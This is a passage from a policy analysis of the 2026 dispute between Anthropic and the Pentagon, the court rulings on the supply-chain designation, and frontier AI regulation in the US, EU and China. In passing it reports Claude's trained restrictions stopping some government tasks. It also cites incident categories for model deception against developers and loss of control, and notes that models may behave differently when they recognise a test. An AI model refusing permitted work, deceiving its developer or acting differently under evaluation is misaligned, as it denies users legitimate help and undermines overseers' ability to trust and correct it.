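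Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from some or all government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats were contradictory because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

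Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that this ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which provide the cloud computing Anthropic needs to operate.

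On 28 February OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Endrias and Rozenshtein suggest that these limits may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because they refer to laws and policies that the government can change.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. The memo described Anthropic as a hostile company that posed an unacceptable risk. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

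*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that Anthropic sued in courts in California and Washington on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin issued an injunction that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the supply chain risk designation under one of the two laws Hegseth had used. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

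On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation under the other law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. MeriTalk explained that Anthropic could then work for other federal agencies but not for the Pentagon, and that defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

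Lin's final ruling on 27 August gave Anthropic nearly everything it had asked for. A week later, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported Michael's reply that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry. His statement was consistent with Lin's ruling, because she had no power to review the designation that was before the D.C. Circuit.

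### Two laws and two courts

Congress passed both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of only one earlier public use of either law, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. Anthropic was the first American company known to have received such a designation.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
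|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence act passed after a 2010 Senate report on supply chains | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Notice to the company | The law requires none, though the Constitution may | Required, but can come afterwards in an urgent case |
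| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful, 25 September |

Under the 2018 law, only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to an exclusion. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge its designation under that section in California, where it also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. A company designated under both laws has to win both cases to get back all its Pentagon work.

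Lin held that "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" refer to covert hostile acts and don't cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The government had first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before use. The government then cited the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version instead. Lin replied that many other software suppliers could do the same.

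The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. By law, Hegseth had to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters to the committees did not say. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it. Government lawyers conceded that no law authorised the boycott.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed.

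The majority also read the 2018 law more broadly than Lin had read the older one. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier could be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress was concerned with deceptive and subversive acts, and that under the majority's reading any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon found unreasonable would count as a threat.

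Both courts could be right about the laws, because "any person" covers more suppliers than "an adversary". Their constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile, because Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority found that officials had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term.

Lin's account fits the evidence on motive better. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. In the California case, the government also said it would have worried about tampering whatever rights the contract gave it, so agreeing to the term might not have protected the company. The majority's point about reliability also has some merit, although one refusal the government cited involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked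 with the agency to fix the problem.

The courts also disagreed about when officials had to notify Anthropic. Lin held that officials should have let the company respond before they acted, since they had shown no urgency. She relied partly on an earlier D.C. Circuit decision that the Pentagon owed such notice to Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before listing it as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit thought prompt notice after the decision, with a fair chance to contest it, was enough for Anthropic.

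On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and it includes only cases in which the full court intervened. Unless the full court intervenes again, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

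### Who should decide on lawful force?

The disagreement is about more than the wording of two laws. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a calmer version of the same case, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a supplier can create a risk without intending sabotage. The argument runs:

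1. Officials who answer to voters should decide how the armed forces use lawful force.
2. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
3. Suppliers should therefore not be able to forbid lawful uses.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, and not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's position is roughly this:

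1. A company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers wrong or unsafe.
2. The government can still buy from someone else or build its own.
3. A refusal therefore takes no decision away from officials, and they have no reason to punish it.

The main disagreement is over whether a refusal stops the government from doing something. Ordinary weapons makers refuse to make some products, and nobody accuses them of taking over the army. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop making them, partly because orders had fallen. It went on selling the Pentagon other equipment. But Textron had not tried to control where the air force dropped the cluster bombs it sold. If a gunmaker sold rifles on condition that soldiers never fired them in cities, most people would probably side with the army.

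Anthropic's restrictions fall somewhere between these examples. Its claim that Claude is too unreliable to run autonomous weapons is like a manufacturer's warning that a product is unfit for a purpose, and the Pentagon is free to test that claim. The ban on mass surveillance is closer to the condition on the rifles, because Claude might be very good at such surveillance.

The Pentagon already accepts some limits from ordinary suppliers. It depends on Lockheed Martin for much of the maintenance of its F-35 fighters because it never bought all the technical data it needs. This has annoyed officials for years, and they have mostly responded by bargaining for the data. If "deny" simply means declining to allow something, it is not obvious why Lockheed Martin would be safe from exclusion.

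Anthropic's argument fails when a supplier has no substitute. If only one company's model could find the flaws that an enemy was using to attack military networks, the armed forces could not defend those networks if the company refused to help. The government would then have a good reason to compel the company, but not to exclude it, since exclusion would also leave the armed forces without a model that could find the flaws. Exclusion makes sense only when the Pentagon has other suppliers, and then it can usually just buy from them.

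The government argued that buying elsewhere might not be enough, because a contractor could still build Claude into something it sold to the Pentagon. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to cover risky subcontractors.

In February 2026 the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its contract within days. Even a developer with a unique model might not have the only one for long, since open models tend to catch up within months. Once an army has downloaded an open model, the developer has no practical way to control how the army uses it. But even a few months is a long time in a war, and all the leading developers could conceivably refuse together. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic,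 though in a personal capacity.

The Pentagon's argument also depends on what "lawful" covers. Congress, which is also elected, has not settled how far the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Where the law sets no limit, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to whoever runs the department. Congress could resolve much of the dispute by passing a law that adopts or rejects the two limits. Voters could then hold someone responsible for the choice, which they can't do when an AI company writes the limits into its terms.

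### How much pressure exclusion creates

The Pentagon's own purchases gave it little leverage over Anthropic. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of the company's annual revenue as of May 2026. Excluding Anthropic became dangerous to the company when it affected other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars.

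Losing Amazon's and Google's data centres would have been even worse, so much of the pressure came from the boycott, which the government had no legal power to impose. An unlawful order can do damage before a court stops it. Lin issued her injunction 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, and a smaller company might have given in by then.

Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen and that it was still speaking freely. Lin attributed both to her injunction, so the company's success since March is weak evidence that the full boycott would have been harmless.

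The government's interest in Anthropic's technology also limited the pressure on the company. In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon.

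Exclusion probably works better as a warning to others. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A contractor that earns most of its income from the Pentagon can't afford a seven-month legal challenge, so it may accept "any lawful use" without complaint. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Henderson saw the same danger.

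A large civilian business protects a developer from exclusion much better than from compulsion. The Defense Production Act applies to a company no matter how many other customers it has. Officials would have more reason to use the Act if they thought a rival state was close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They might also put pressure on a developer in other ways, for instance by delaying a government review it needed before releasing a model.

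The administration has directed some of its steps at its own agencies. It issued a security memorandum on military AI in June 2026, and on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A president can use memorandums and task forces to coordinate agencies without waiting for Congress, but neither can give officials new legal powers over a private company. If a developer refused to supply a model the task force wanted, the government would still need a contract or a law that allowed it to compel or exclude the company.

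### China's means of directing companies

The Chinese government has broader legal powers over its developers. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows it to requisition civilian property for military needs after declaring a mobilisation, and requires it to pay compensation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Officials can also put pressure on a developer without invoking a law, because the state has influence as an investor and the Communist Party has branches inside large private companies.

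Through its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to make civilian research, companies and infrastructure useful to the armed forces, and military technology useful to the civilian economy. President Xi Jinping raised the policy to a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 he took charge of a central commission to run it. It covers much more than AI, including shipbuilding, space and transport.

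A Chinese developer that publicly refused the armed forces, as Anthropic did, would take an enormous risk and would be unlikely to find a court willing to overrule the defence minister. Outsiders might never hear about a company's reluctance, so the absence of public disputes in China is poor evidence that its developers cooperate willingly.

Even so, the Chinese military gets much of its AI by buying it. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won many of them, but so did universities and private companies with no reported state ownership. Published contracts leave out secret work, so the true mix of suppliers may differ.

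A state can force a company to supply an existing product, but compulsion is less useful for getting engineers to solve a new problem well. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to avoid ties to the military, because the United States restricts dealings with companies it considers part of the Chinese military. The Chinese government could force them to cooperate anyway, but they would then risk losing foreign customers and suppliers that help pay for their research.

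## Regulation of private developers by law

A government can also leave developers in private hands and limit what they do by law. The same legal system made those companies possible. Property law lets a developer own its chips and keep its model weights secret. Even a developer that wants the government to stay out of its business relies on the government to punish anyone who steals those weights. Contract law lets a developer rent data centres and sell access to a model on terms that courts will enforce. Company law gives its shareholders limited liability, so they can lose only the money they invested. In *The Code of Capital* (2019), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor argues that rules like these turn ordinary assets into lasting wealth.

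Limited liability can weaken a developer's incentive to invest in safety because it caps what the owners can lose. Suppose safeguards costing $50 million would cut the chance of a disaster from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, and the disaster would do $100 billion of damage. The safeguards would prevent $100 million of expected damage, so they are worth buying. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can't pay more than that in compensation. If victims had only an 80 per cent chance of winning in court, the safeguards would save the company an expected $16 million, and it would have no financial reason to buy them.

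*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares lawsuits after harm occurs with safety rules made in advance. Lawsuits work better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and they cost less to administer because most companies never cause the harm. Rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI developers know far more about their risks than officials do, but they could also cause more damage than they could pay for, so there is a case for using both.

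### Five kinds of restraint

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or report what it knows. Liability lets people sue a developer to make it pay for harm or stop causing it. Testing rules require a developer to examine a model before release but let the company decide whether to release it. Licensing bars a developer from releasing a model until officials approve. Prohibition forbids it to build or release certain kinds of model. The table gives an example of each, from weakest to strongest.

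| Restraint and example | Who it covers | Main duty | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
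| Liability: California's suit against OpenAI | Any company that endangers the public | Do not create a public nuisance | Court orders and payments | Filed on 16 November, undecided |
| Testing: the EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
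| Licensing: China's rules on generative AI | Public services in mainland China that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and register | Suspension, and fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |
| Prohibition: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Every person and company | Do not develop or deploy superintelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" | Proposed in Congress |

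California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had dropped the bill's liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026), these developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with generally 15 days in California, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further by requiring a yearly independent audit of safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

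The state fines are small for the largest companies. At its May 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million every 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of annual revenue, would cost it about $1.4 billion.

Liability can cost a company more, but it is slower and less predictable. One basis for it is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He then subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta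 Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Attorney General, 2026).

California took about three months to move from an investigation to a lawsuit. Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance law applies. Paint makers paid $305 million in 2019 to settle a California case over lead paint, but Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable general-purpose models themselves, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed most duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, but left the timing of the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

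The United States has voluntary testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, tells agencies to design a framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make government testing compulsory.

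China's measures formally require a security assessment and registration. In practice they work much like a licence, because a company can't lawfully launch a public chatbot until the authorities accept its filing. A technical standard for the assessment specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, many of which concern politically forbidden content.

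According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill is therefore broader than its name suggests, since AGI would meet that definition even if it were no more intelligent than people. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that less capable advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and that their development would pause until a new department had written safety rules. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

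### Two federal proposals

Two other American proposals fall between testing and licensing, because a developer could release a model unless someone stepped in to stop it. One is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The other is a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers of requirements for AI developers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would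 have to hire an independent verification organisation, which a new under secretary of commerce would license.

The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", first for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Disobeying could cost $10 million per violation per day.

Hashim (2026) compares the two in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators, but those evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court. Hashim considers the draft better on company security, models escaping containment and AI that automates AI research.

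LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed the bill pending in a House committee in September. It too will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it becomes law first.

### A dangerous ability a week before release

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue plans to release a model in seven days. Its staff discover that the model can break into hospital networks without human help. Nobody has been hurt, nobody has stolen the weights, and the model is still under the company's control. The table shows how each law or proposal would apply to this case if it were fully in force.

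| Regime | What the developer would have to do | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Follow its own framework and summarise its risk assessment at release | Nobody under SB 53, though a judge might under other state law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, after registering with the state | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risk before offering the model in the EU | The European Commission, within the EU |
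| China's measures | Pass the assessment and register before a public launch in China | The internet regulator |
| US order of 2 June | Nothing, though it may offer the government access | Nobody under the order |
| FRONTIER Act | Apply its framework, give its verifier access, and publish its risk assessment by the release date | The secretary of commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Undergo periodic outside evaluation | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
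| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Wait for federal approval | The new AI department |

If a developer found that its new model could break into hospitals, California would not require an incident report, because no incident would have happened. The incident rule in the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the same gap. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. A company would have 72 hours to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, even if the model was its least capable one.

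The developer's own framework matters more here. If the developer promised not to release a model with this ability until certain safeguards worked, SB 53 would make that promise legally binding. A vaguer framework would leave the company free to release the model. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this difference by letting the under secretary set minimum requirements.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would probably learn of the ability through the verifier. If the verifier learned of it on the first day and took two days to judge the risk imminent, it would have until the sixth day to tell the secretary. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding and, if there was no time, could do so without first giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A week is just about enough if the verifier learns of the ability at once.

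Anthropic's draft bill would require an extra step. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the evaluator's deadline would be 72 hours after its assessment ends. The Commerce Department would then have to prepare a petition, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator.

A court or official deciding whether to delay a release has to compare two costs. Delay is worthwhile when

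*p* · *H* > *D*

where *p* is how much the delay lowers the chance of a disaster, *H* is the damage the disaster would do, and *D* is the cost of waiting. If waiting costs $5 billion and the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the delay has to lower the chance by more than 5 percentage points. Anthropic's draft tells the court to consider *D*, the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it does not tell the court to consider the harm from letting the release go ahead. Commerce would presumably raise that harm in its petition, but the wording still favours release.

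Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved first, since Hegseth's unlawful boycott stood for 27 days before a court suspended it. The FRONTIER Act addresses this danger by letting the company challenge an order afterwards in an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it. That seems better when a mistaken release could be permanent. Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded, although a developer that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a model later.

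Existing foreign rules might not help much either. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU, but it would struggle to evaluate one within a week, and its developer could release it elsewhere. China's regulator can refuse a launch, but an assessment focused mainly on forbidden content could miss a model's ability to hack.

The June order is formally even weaker. But a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review if it hopes for government contracts or is waiting for the White House to decide on a release, as OpenAI was in July.

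### Federal law against state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject (express pre-emption). The president can't do this alone. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week later. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have overridden state laws without replacing them.

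The argument has since moved to what the states should get in exchange for having their laws blocked. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). That month Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules, and states would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how people use AI.

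The wording matters for California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which could probably continue under the FRONTIER Act because public nuisance law applies to every industry. Anthropic's draft would go further and prevent state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, which might rule out the order California would most want in an emergency. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to rewrite part of the draft.

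The usual argument for a single federal law is that complying with fifty different state laws would be expensive. So far the states have mostly copied each other. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on both. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same three elements in all of them: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that met the strictest version of each rule would usually satisfy the others. The case for federal pre-emption would be stronger if one state required what another forbade.

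New York's law lets a state office accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This can avoid duplication without Congress having to override the state law.

If pre-emption began on the day the FRONTIER Act became law, the public could lose state protections long before federal ones replaced them. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The duty to hire a verifier would begin no sooner than a year after the under secretary licensed one that could take on a client, so it might not apply until the middle of 2028.

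Pre-emption is riskier when the federal law can't adapt. Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so strengthening the law would take another act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary write and update rules, but officials could not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, only raise them. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, it could fall outside the law.

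### The argument for keeping the state at arm's length

Supporters of regulated private development rely on an argument like this:

1. Competition between private developers is worth keeping.
2. The state can specify the harms it wants to prevent.
3. Officials can verify whether developers comply.
4. The state should therefore set limits by law and leave the remaining decisions to developers.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, accepts the first premise but doubts that a central regulator could do what the other two require. He thinks a government agency would be too slow and lack the necessary expertise. Because AI is useful for almost everything, an agency that controlled it could also gain influence over much of the economy and public debate. He is also wary of leaving the rules to lawsuits, in which judges and juries would make policy case by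 case.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a private body neglected its work, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection. This would give developers a reason to choose a careful body.

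The first premise is the easiest to defend. Competition lets customers switch developers, which helps both companies unhappy with one developer's terms and governments, like the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. Officials also make mistakes, and if the state were the only developer, its mistakes would affect everyone.

Competition can also push companies to release models before they are ready. A developer that delays a release for a month to fix a problem may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds both removes most of that disadvantage, at least at home, though opponents of regulation reply that foreign rivals would still gain. Rules can themselves reduce competition if compliance costs are fixed. A $5 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but would take a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $50 million. Size thresholds are a reasonable answer, as long as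 small developers can't build the most dangerous models.

### Can the state specify the harms?

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

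That is specific enough for the hospital case but excludes many other harms. A thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none would meet the threshold. Property does not include the value of shares, so a stock market crash would not count as property damage however much investors lost. Neither would a gradual loss of jobs. Other laws can deal with some of these harms, but a government that relied on the FRONTIER Act alone would regulate only sudden disasters.

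The bill lets a private verifier approve a model if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore approve a model with a 1 per cent chance of killing 100,000 people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, if its medical benefits looked large enough. Companies can estimate benefits from sales and trials, but nobody has a good record from which to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. The standard leaves the verifier to decide how much risk to accept, which is a political judgement.

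Ball's proposal has this difficulty too, because a private body would have to draw the same line, with less public accountability. It does allow several bodies to try different standards, which is useful when mistakes are small and people can learn from them, but much less useful when one mistake could be a catastrophe.

Liability depends less on foresight than regulation does, since a court can respond to a harm that no legislator predicted. Giving certified developers a shield against lawsuits would weaken that protection. If a customer used a certified model to attack a hospital, the patients might have nobody to sue who could pay damages. A shield would be easier to justify if it covered only compliance with a specific safety standard, and not carelessness in general.

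### What verification needs

Verification requires people who understand the models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of at most $10 million, less than Anthropic takes in every two hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by comparison, spends close to $1 billion a year, recovers most of it through fees on the companies it regulates, and stations at least two inspectors at nearly every operating nuclear plant. The FRONTIER Act would also charge fees, but those in its registration section would cover only the cost of registration.

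States are starting to hire staff to regulate AI developers. New York's financial regulator has a new office to oversee large developers, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November. The new staff will depend heavily on what developers tell them, because the RAISE Act mainly requires disclosure.

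Inspectors also need access to more than the finished product. A public model may refuse to help with hacking, but someone might bypass the refusals or train them away, so testers need a version without refusals to learn what the model could do. Inspectors need records of incidents and earlier tests, and employees who report problems need protection, which SB 53 gives to some of them. Even with good access, inspectors may misjudge a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

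The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Companies could impose security rules, but the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access. The yearly auditors of smaller developers would be in a weaker position, since a company could restrict their note-taking and require them to work on its premises.

Under both federal proposals, developers could choose and pay their own checkers. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI warns that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Evidence from pollution auditing supports his worry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally hired its own auditor. For about half the plants,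 the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

AI risks are much harder to measure than smoke, so rechecking would be less reliable. But the government could copy the random assignment and central payment as soon as there were several qualified verifiers. The FRONTIER Act instead forbids payments that depend on an audit's result, requires rules on conflicts of interest, and lets the under secretary revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe.

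Private verifiers could pay higher salaries than the government, which is an advantage of Ball's approach. But officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad verifier. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, even though it no longer understood that work well enough to check it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

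### How regulated private development could work

In the most plausible American version of regulation, developers would still choose what to build and when to sell it. Verifiers would work inside the largest companies all year, states would help enforce federal rules, and the secretary of commerce would rarely need to stop a model. Courts would hear claims from people harmed by AI. This arrangement requires no new technology, but Congress would have to pass a law and pay for the staff to enforce it.

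The orders would provide only temporary protection against any ability that open models could soon copy. A 45-day order followed by a 90-day one lasts about four and a half months, which is close to open models' shortest recent lag in hacking skills. Hospitals would need to repair their networks in that time.

The arrangement also assumes that emergencies are unusual. The secretary could renew an order every 90 days after a new finding of imminent risk. If each new generation of models justified such orders, officials would in effect decide which models companies could use, even internally. Private shareholders would still own the developers but would have lost much of the control that makes ownership valuable.

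## State absorption: would governments take over AI development?

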